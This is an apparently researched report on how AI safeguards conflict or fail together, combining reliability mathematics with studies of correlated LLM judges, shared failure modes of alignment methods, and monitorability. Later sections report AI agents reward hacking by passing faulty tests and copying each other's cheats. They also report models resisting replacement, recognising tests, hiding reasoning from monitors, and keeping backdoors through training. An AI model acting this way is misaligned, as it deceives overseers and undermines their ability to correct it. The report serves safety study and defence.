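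| Protection applied first | Conflicts, out of 48 sequences | Conflicts that reversed over a tenth of the first gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 | 20 |
| Safety | 18 | 10 |
| Privacy | 9 | 1 |

About a fifth of all sequences lost a substantial part of the earlier protection. Much of this came from adversarial safety training, which reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all twelve cases where it followed either fairness method. In many other sequences, the second defence strengthened the first.

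Results for one model did not reliably predict results for another. A privacy method applied after ordinary safety training reversed 70% of the safety gain on a small Gemma model. On a larger Gemma model, the same sequence cut the rate of harmful responses from 27% to 14%. Meng and colleagues ran each sequence only once, so some of this variation may be noise. The models are also far smaller than the ones companies sell.

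Researchers examined the models' activations in 11 cases to find out why defences conflict. A defence works partly by shifting activations along a direction related to harmful requests, and in some of the conflicts the defence applied later partly reversed this shift. This resembles the overlap between evaluation awareness and refusal, where changing one also changed the other.

### Testing combinations and choosing an order

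A developer who needs both privacy and safety methods should probably remove the data first and do the safety training afterwards. When Meng and colleagues applied a privacy method after a safety method, it reversed up to 70% of the safety gain. In the opposite order, the safety method never reversed more than about 5% of the privacy gain. Removing the data first isn't always possible, since a request to delete data may arrive years after the safety training. For safety and fairness, the second method could undo most of the first one's gain in either order, so changing the order wouldn't be enough.

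Kolbeinsson and colleagues similarly recommend unlearning before compression. They found that editing worked better after they deleted weights than before, but when they instead compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, the better order depended on the method.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six measures can form 30 ordered pairs, ten can form 90, and the same ten can follow one another in 3.6 million different orders. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a checklist for predicting conflicts without running experiments. It looks for two causes:

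1. The later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Some owners watermark a model by training it to respond oddly to secret inputs, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. This relies on the model's ability to learn hidden triggers, which adversarial training suppresses.
2. The later defence overwrites the earlier one's changes, as when both retrain the whole model.

The checklist achieved a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 previously untested combinations, where guessing would score 50%. The simple rule that defences are compatible if they act at different stages of development scored 36%.

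Those tests used image classifiers, and the checklist seems too pessimistic for language models. All six methods that Meng and colleagues tried alter the model, so reading the second cause literally, we would expect a conflict in all 144 sequences, but they found 57. The checklist is still useful for deciding which pairs to test first. *Amulet* (2025), a software library, lets researchers measure how a defence affects risks it wasn't designed for.

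Developers can also modify the later defence. Meng and colleagues added a penalty for pushing activations back along the directions in which the earlier defence had shifted them. In six sequences where the defences conflicted, this reduced the damage to the earlier one, and the later one still improved what it was meant to improve. Training for several goals at once avoids the question of order, but Duddu, Zhang and Asokan note that researchers have struggled to make this work for more than two defences.

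### Less care behind more protection

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered adding guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Apart from failures with a shared cause, he was mainly concerned about behaviour. People who know that others are also on watch may take less care ("social shirking"), and managers who believe a system is well protected may run it closer to its limits ("overcompensation"). Adding guards also raises the chance of employing an insider who would help an attacker. If one guard in a thousand would do so, the chance is 2% at a site with 20 guards and nearly 6% at a site with 60.

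Darley and Latané (1968) found a large shirking effect in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students talked over an intercom and then heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each respond with probability 0.31, independently, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, so the four extra listeners would not have made help more likely.

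Guards and safety reviewers probably shirk less than strangers on an intercom, because they have assigned duties. The experiment is most relevant where a team has several monitors and no one person is responsible for the alarms. Two reviewers who each sign off on the same transcript may catch fewer problems than one would expect from their individual records, especially if each knows the other will read it. A manager can reduce the effect by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and by planting known problems to see who finds them.

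The evidence on overcompensation comes mainly from road safety, where economists call it risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman (1975) compared American road deaths with the reductions engineers expected from mandatory safety devices, and concluded that drivers' responses had offset nearly all the benefit. Some of the data suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died. Later findings have mostly been more favorable to the devices. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the US government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly.

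Full cancellation therefore seems to be the exception among drivers. AI companies may compensate more than drivers do, because they decide explicitly when a system is safe enough to release, and a new safeguard can change that decision. Fable 5 launched weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have because Anthropic gave it a very strict biology filter. Such a trade can still be worthwhile. If a filter stops 80% of the harm from each use, total harm falls unless use grows fivefold or more. But any growth in use makes the safety gain smaller than 80%, and a funder who pays for such a filter should expect the company to use part of the benefit to release sooner.

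The effect on pedestrians is the more worrying part of Peltzman's result. Similarly, a safeguard that protects a company's own customers or reputation can encourage the company to take risks that fall on others. This is one reason to pair safeguards with release rules that don't automatically relax when the company adds a new safeguard.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Outside scrutiny of a powerful model conflicts with security because it gives more people access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. Embedding an evaluator increases that number, and METR's two security incidents show that evaluators are targets too.

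The size of this conflict depends on what the evaluators can access. If everyone with access to the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, a company with 200 such employees has an 18.1% yearly chance of a leak, and six evaluators with the same access would raise it to 18.6%. If the company limited access to ten employees, the chance would be 1.0% without the evaluators and 1.6% with them. The evaluators add about half a percentage point in both cases, but they account for more than a third of the risk in the second, so better security makes outside access look worse. Most evaluators don't need to copy the weights, however. Most of the added risk disappears if they instead send the model questions, read its activations on the company's own machines and inspect internal records.

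Keeping a model's reasoning secret can also preserve it as a warning signal. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among other factors. It also said it wanted to monitor the reasoning, and so couldn't train the model to keep it presentable. A company that publishes its models' raw reasoning has a strong motive to clean it up, with the effect seen in Google's training run. But if the reasoning is hidden from everyone, outsiders have to take the company's word for what it contains. Showing raw reasoning to evaluators under an agreement, as several companies have done with METR, allows outside checks without creating the same pressure.

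### Model welfare and control

A newer dispute is about whether caring for AI systems' welfare makes them harder to control. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), Suleyman later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models told in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

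This negative cross-effect could occur whether or not models are conscious, because a model that has learned to value its own continuation might resist being shut down or retrained. But the claim is about what models learn in training, while Anthropic's ban restricts what users may do. The ban could affect what models learn only indirectly, for instance if later models learn about it from their training data.

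Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and its ban exempts research, so tests that put a model under pressure can continue. It has also argued that some welfare measures help with control. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), the company promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, partly because some Claude models in tests had taken misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. On this view, preserving the weights should make models less likely to resist replacement.

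Both effects are plausible. To compare them, researchers could train copies of a model on documents that describe its welfare as important, unimportant or unknown, then measure how often each copy resists shutdown. Until someone runs this experiment on capable models, neither position warrants much confidence.

Protecting AI welfare could also conflict with safety, regardless of how models behave. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) point out in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* that safety researchers constrain, deceive, monitor and alter AI systems in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if those systems were moral patients. In that case, strong welfare protections could rule out some of the tests on which safety depends.

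### What interference does to a budget

Negative interactions can change the best way to spend a budget, though mild ones may not. Say two agendas each have diminishing returns and each reduces the benefit of the other:

S = √x + √y − k·√(xy)

Here x and y are spending in millions of dollars, and k is the strength of the interference. For any k above zero, the cross-partial derivative is negative. A funder who has $10 million and starts with two empty fields gets these results:

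| Interference (k) | Best split | Result of the best split | Result of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 : 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 5 : 5 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 9 : 1 | 3.25 | 3.22 |
| 0.4 | 10 : 0 | 3.16 | 2.47 |

At k = 0.2, interference reduces the result by more than a fifth, but an even split is still best because returns diminish quickly within each agenda. At k = 0.4, the funder does better to fund only one agenda. Once the first has $10 million, even a small grant to the second lowers the total, because it undoes more of the first agenda's work than it adds.

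Strong interference between agendas reverses some of the earlier advice for small donors. A neglected agenda that complements a well-funded one is a good place to give, but if the two strongly interfere, the size of the well-funded agenda is a reason not to fund the neglected one, at least until someone has made them compatible.

If k is 0.4, a funder should be willing to pay anything less than $5 million to remove the interference entirely, because an even split of the remaining money would still beat putting all $10 million into one agenda. If k is 0.2, the limit is about $4 million. Testing combined safeguards, or rebuilding a monitor so that training never touches its signal, costs much less. But this work doesn't clearly belong to either agenda, so a funder who judges each one by its own results may never receive a proposal for it.

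## How common causes limit the gain from added layers

Two safeguards that do not interfere with each other can still fail together, because one event or weakness may defeat both. For example, a power cut silences every alarm on the same circuit. When safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, the failures are correlated, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk that all the safeguards fail.

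### The formula for two layers

Score each layer 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The probability that both fail is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. For layers that fail with probabilities p1 and p2 and have correlation ρ, this gives:

P(both fail) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If each of two layers fails 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. The first term is the probability if the failures were independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. Adding the second layer still cuts the risk from 10% to 3.7%, but independence would have cut it to 1%. Once the first layer has failed, the second fails 37% of the time instead of 10%.

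A given correlation between failures raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. With ρ = 0.05, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1.45% of the time, which isn't much worse than the 1% expected if they were independent. Two independent layers that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million, but the same correlation raises that to 51 in a million.

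### A floor under the risk

A simpler model shows what happens with many layers. With probability c, a common cause defeats every layer at once. Otherwise the n layers fail independently, each with probability q:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time overall, and c = 0.05. Then q is about 0.053, since the common cause accounts for half of each layer's failures.

| Layers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with the common cause |
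|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The second layer removes nearly half the risk, the third removes a quarter of a percentage point, and no number of layers can bring the risk below c. With only two layers, reducing c from 5% to 1% would lower the risk to 1.3%.

The probability of staying safe in this model is (1 − c)(1 − qⁿ), because safety requires that no common cause occurs and that at least one layer works. The formula for detection and response has the same form. Work on removing common causes therefore complements work on the layers, even though the layers are substitutes for each other. The complementarity is weak when c is small, since eliminating a 5% common cause makes the layers only about 5% more valuable. A better reason to work on the common cause is that it accounts for 95% of the risk that remains after the second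 layer.

### A weak layer that fails differently

Suppose a developer has a layer that fails 10% of the time and can add one more. One candidate also fails 10% of the time, but it resembles the existing layer, and their failures have a correlation of 0.3. The other candidate fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing layer. Both layers would fail together 3.7% of the time with the similar candidate and 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2) with the weaker one, so the developer should choose the weaker one.

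The uncorrelated layer would be the better choice as long as it failed less than 37% of the time. The similar layer would be better only if its correlation with the existing layer were below about 0.11. Testing each candidate alone would show that one fails twice as often as the other, but it would not measure either candidate's correlation with the existing layer, so a developer who ranked them by those scores would pick the wrong one.

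### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority output. Software engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

The 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment were students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California. Each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

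Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right output on 99% of tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so distance between the teams didn't prevent them. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

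Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy still helped on average in the experiment. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note that the average group of three programs, deciding by majority, was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

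### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs the system will meet, the joint failure probability is:

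E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each of those, and no program fails on the rest. The average program fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of inputs, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

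This also explains where a floor like c can come from. If the system needs only one working program, adding programs cannot reduce the risk below the share of inputs on which every possible program fails. Under majority voting, adding programs makes a wrong answer more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which reliability peaked at seven programs. In another of their hypothetical cases, the system needed 17 programs to get the failure probability below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted five.

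### Different methods

In the Eckhardt-Lee model every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability for methods A and B becomes:

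E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs are long and half are short. Method A fails on 15% of long inputs and 5% of short ones, and method B does the reverse, so each fails 10% of the time overall. Two teams using A fail together 1.25% of the time. A team using A and a team using B fail together 0.75% of the time, which is less than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

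Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. But even when the covariance is positive, two different, equally good methods normally beat one method used twice. If a system has five layers and needs only one of them to work, and three equally good methods are available, AABBC is a better design than AAABC. The advantage isn't guaranteed when two out of three layers have to work. It can also disappear if the second method is bad enough, since a method that fails nearly everywhere adds little, however different it is.

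Recent evidence comes from programs written by language models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write thousands of solutions to three programming-contest problems, and compared them with old human solutions. Pairs of model-written programs tended to fail on the same tests, as pairs of human ones did. Pairing a human program with a model's usually worked best. For one problem, they compared programs that failed on an average of one test in 100,000:

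| Pair | How many times less often the pair fails than one program |
|---|---|
| Two by language models | 119 |
| Two by people | 212 |
| One of each | 407 |
| Any two, if failures were independent | 100,000 |

The mixed pair was nearly twice as good as the human pair but still failed together about 250 times as often as it would have if its members failed independently. On another problem, some groups of mixed pairs did better than they would have with independent failures. These were small, well-defined tasks, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to other software, let alone to AI safeguards.

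Making a model's output more random made its programs' failures less similar on two of the three problems, but had no effect on how much it helped to pair them with a human-written program. Among the human-written programs, pairing C with the closely related C++ often did no better than pairing two programs in the same language, while pairing C++ with Java or Pascal did better.

### More teams or more methods

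Separate teams and different methods are both forms of diversity, but they protect against different failures. A second team using the first team's method will avoid some of its slips, which lowers q, but will probably find the same cases hard, which leaves most of c in place. A funder who already supports three teams on one method of monitoring models should therefore expect more protection from a team working on a different method than from a fourth team on the same one, unless the new method is much worse. This applies to funding safeguards that will be used together. Funding several teams may still be the best way to make a single method work at all.

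Whether two safety methods come from the same organisation is a poor guide to whether they differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Two AI monitors bought from rival companies may therefore make the same mistakes. Anthropic's probe and classifier, by contrast, came from one company but used different evidence.

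Funders can also pay for work on the common cause. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways their components could fail together and change the designs to prevent those failures, rather than relying on chance to make the components differ.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to quantify common-cause failures. For example, a fire, a design error or a bad maintenance procedure can disable all of a reactor's identical emergency pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of such events and use it to estimate "alpha factors", where α_k is the share of failure events in a group of components that disable exactly k of them.

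*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists the general estimates that analysts have used or proposed since 1998. By these estimates, 1.7% to 4.7% of failure events in groups of two components disable both, and 0.3% to 1.9% of those in groups of four disable all four.

Even such small percentages matter a great deal for reliable equipment. Suppose each pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, 2.6% of failure events disable both pumps in a pair, and 0.3% disable all four in a group of four. Both pumps in a pair then fail about 50 times in a million attempts, and all four in a group fail about 12 times in a million. If failures were independent, those rates would be once in a million and once in a million million. Going from two pumps to four therefore cuts the risk of total failure by a factor of about four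 instead of a million.

The figures also vary by cause and by type of equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives starting estimates for failures due to the environment, such as debris or extreme temperatures, that are two to three times the general ones. Its estimates for faults inside a component, such as wear, are about half the general ones. Strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, have factors two to three times the general estimate, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower. A single correlation figure for all AI safeguards would probably be as misleading as a single figure for all these causes and types of equipment.

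### Measuring joint failures

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't assume any particular level of dependence between layers and have to measure it. Measuring dependence gets harder as the layers improve, because fewer failures leave analysts with very little data. The American reactor database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and only 13 in 2017–2020.

For some equipment, there is almost no data on common-cause failures. Only five American nuclear plants of the relevant type have two or more steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, and Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found no common-cause failures among them in 15 years. Their estimates for these pumps are therefore close to the general figure they started from, which is based mostly on other equipment. AI developers replace their models and safeguards so often that they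 will struggle to collect even this much data.

Testing is also a limited way to check whether layers fail independently. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure. Two layers that each fail once in a thousand demands would together fail once in a million if they were independent, and confirming that rate would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability required of life-critical software, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

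For the weaker safeguards around AI models, testers can check for independence more easily by collecting attacks that have already beaten the first layer and trying only those on the second. When each layer fails 10% of the time, about 10 out of 100 such attacks should get through the second layer if the layers fail independently, and about 37 if the correlation between their failures is 0.3. Testers who already have the attacks could distinguish those two results in a few hours.

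This check assumes that both layers face the same attacks, but a determined attacker may use different ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) points out that if an attacker tailors a new attack to each safeguard, testers no longer have a common set of inputs on which to compare failures. They then have to attack all the layers at once and count the attempts that get past every layer. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. This limit applies only to attackers no more skilled than the testers.

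## Failure modes that AI safety methods share

Testers can measure how often safeguards fail together only for safeguards that exist now, and only against attackers they can hire or imitate. No such record exists for methods meant for much more capable systems, so Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, inferred from how each method works which conditions might defeat it. They call a condition a failure mode if it gives the method a non-negligible chance of failing. Two methods that look different may add little to each other if they have the same failure modes.

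### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Three of the methods Dung and Mai chose train a model on judgements made by people or other models. With human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and with AI feedback, another model rates them against written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will learn what was intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

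Debate and amplification are ways to supervise a system on questions that people can't judge unaided. Representation engineering includes steering a model towards or away from concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

The failure modes are:

- **Tax:** developers can't or won't pay the method's safety tax.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
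- **Deception:** models begin pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- **Judging:** evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learned in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

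In the table, "yes" means that the method is vulnerable.

| Method | Tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
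| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Each entry is a judgement that Dung and Mai defend in a sentence or two. Human feedback avoids collusion because many people provide the ratings and no AI takes part. It fails at extreme capability because people can't tell whether a statement far beyond their knowledge is true. Debate is supposed to work even then, but Dung and Mai doubt that it always would, since gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans in any format. Weak-to-strong training is vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability, which could leave the current models too weak to supervise the next ones.

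AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback has five of them. These are the cheap methods that fit the way companies already train models, but a developer who uses all three is exposed to nearly the same failure modes as a developer who uses one. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, which threatens every method except Scientist AI.

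Dung and Mai recommend much more research on combining debate with representation engineering. The combination may be hard to build because debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies mostly train the abilities first. They also knew of no leading model that had debate built in. They would like publicly funded projects to pursue Scientist AI as well, because companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept the competitive disadvantage it would bring.

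### How far to trust the table

Counting shared failure modes can make a pair of methods look safer than it is. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none, but if nobody pays for Scientist AI, representation engineering has to work alone, and early deception could defeat it. Suppose developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI 70% of the time, early deception arises 20% of the time, and the two are independent. Both methods could then fail 14% of the time.

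The count can also overstate the risk that methods fail together, because a failure mode only gives a method a chance of failing. If a shared condition arises one time in five and gives each of two methods an independent 30% chance of failing, they fail together 1.8% of the time, though a reader who saw two identical rows might guess 20%.

Dung and Mai's text disagrees with their table in places. They warn in the text that AI systems working on different parts of an amplified task may deceive people or collude, but mark amplification as safe from both in the table. They call extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it "unclear" in the table. In the discussion, they also describe representation engineering as having a moderate safety tax and as free of the generalisation problem, contrary to its row in the table. The October 2025 preprint and the version published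 in July 2026 have the same table and the same disagreements.

In their recommendations, Dung and Mai single out Scientist AI and amplification as the methods with the fewest failure modes. But if the text of their paper is right, amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

They call their analysis exploratory and restrict it to methods that shape the model itself. They leave out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently. The table is therefore evidence of overlap among alignment methods, but it can't show whether evaluations fail when interpretability does.

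Some experiments support the suspicion that methods overlap more than their names suggest. Dung and Mai cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which human feedback, training on examples of good answers and adversarial training together could fail to remove a model's backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Researchers had also proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a later finding that the two work in similar ways.

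### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI feedback and much monitoring use one language model to check another. These checks work less well if the checker shares blind spots with the model it checks or with other checkers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Even independent errors would match more often than random choices, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

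Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. They also tested how similarity affects AI overseers. A large Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. All nine judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, and accuracy did not explain this preference.

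Similarity between models also made weak-to-strong training less effective, because students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. If capable models keep becoming more similar, developers will gain less from using one to train another.

Adding more judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Human annotators disagreed about many of these pairs, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth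 only about two independent votes when it chose the better of two answers.

Newer models are more accurate judges, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

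Their averages allow a rough comparison of two pairs:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, each wrong 8% of the time | 4.8% | 6% |
| One leading model and one small model that is wrong 34% of the time | 3.6% | 35% |

The pair with the poor judge misses fewer errors, but the two judges disagree on a third of all cases, which someone then has to settle. A majority vote loses this advantage. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of the three leading models was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. Adding a weak but different judge is therefore useful mainly when disagreements lead to a closer look, rather than being settled by majority vote.

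*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error every judge makes produces no disagreement, so a developer who investigates only the cases where judges disagree will never find it.

These studies make it unwise to assume by default that monitors that read text fail independently, though none measured whether several monitors miss the same act of sabotage by a model trying to hide it. Monitors that use other evidence may do better, as Anthropic's probe did when its developers combined it with a classifier.

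### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because one sees what another has done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to pass the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

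Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' work, which labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

At these rates, copying makes joint failure much more common. If the first agent cheats 7% of the time and the second copies it at the rates Vaid found, both cheat in 6.6% of pairs. If the agents had the same overall rates but did not influence each other, both would cheat in 0.7% of pairs.

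A safeguard that blocks bad work but leaves it visible to other agents may prevent one failure and encourage another. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

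Some models and arrangements resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12%, compared with 30% without them. Cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates could be very different in other settings.

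Similar failures have happened in real use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that fraudulent proofs spread through a swarm of Google DeepMind agents via a shared library that automatically took in every accepted proof. How much the sharing contributed is less clear. In another case, agents found a message board full of exploits, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they had probably been looking for ways to cheat already.

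The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same whether agents worked alone or together, so a developer who tests agents one at a time won't see the problem. Keeping separate records for each team would reduce it but would also prevent some useful cooperation.

### Recognised tests and hidden reasoning

A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently and get a misleading score. Developers use test results to check whether alignment training worked and to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator with a pass mark would use them too, so one misleading score can lead to errors in all three judgements. Filters against human misuse and security for the model's weights don't depend on that score, and monitors can still catch the model misbehaving in real use.

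Visible reasoning supports an even wider range of work. Monitors read it while a model runs, testers read it to check whether the model noticed the test, and investigators use it to reconstruct incidents. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI has so far relied partly on written reasoning for this monitoring.

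That support is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 summary from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what they write when told to. Some of these changes came sooner than the institute's researchers had expected. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

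In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that better pretraining improves unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Because these are ordinary ways to improve a model, visible reasoning can become less useful for monitoring even without a mistake like the misdirected penalty in Google's training run.

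A model that writes down less of its reasoning also gives testers fewer signs that it has recognised a test. The main fallback is to read the model's activations, but AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a report based on 25 expert interviews, says that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate.

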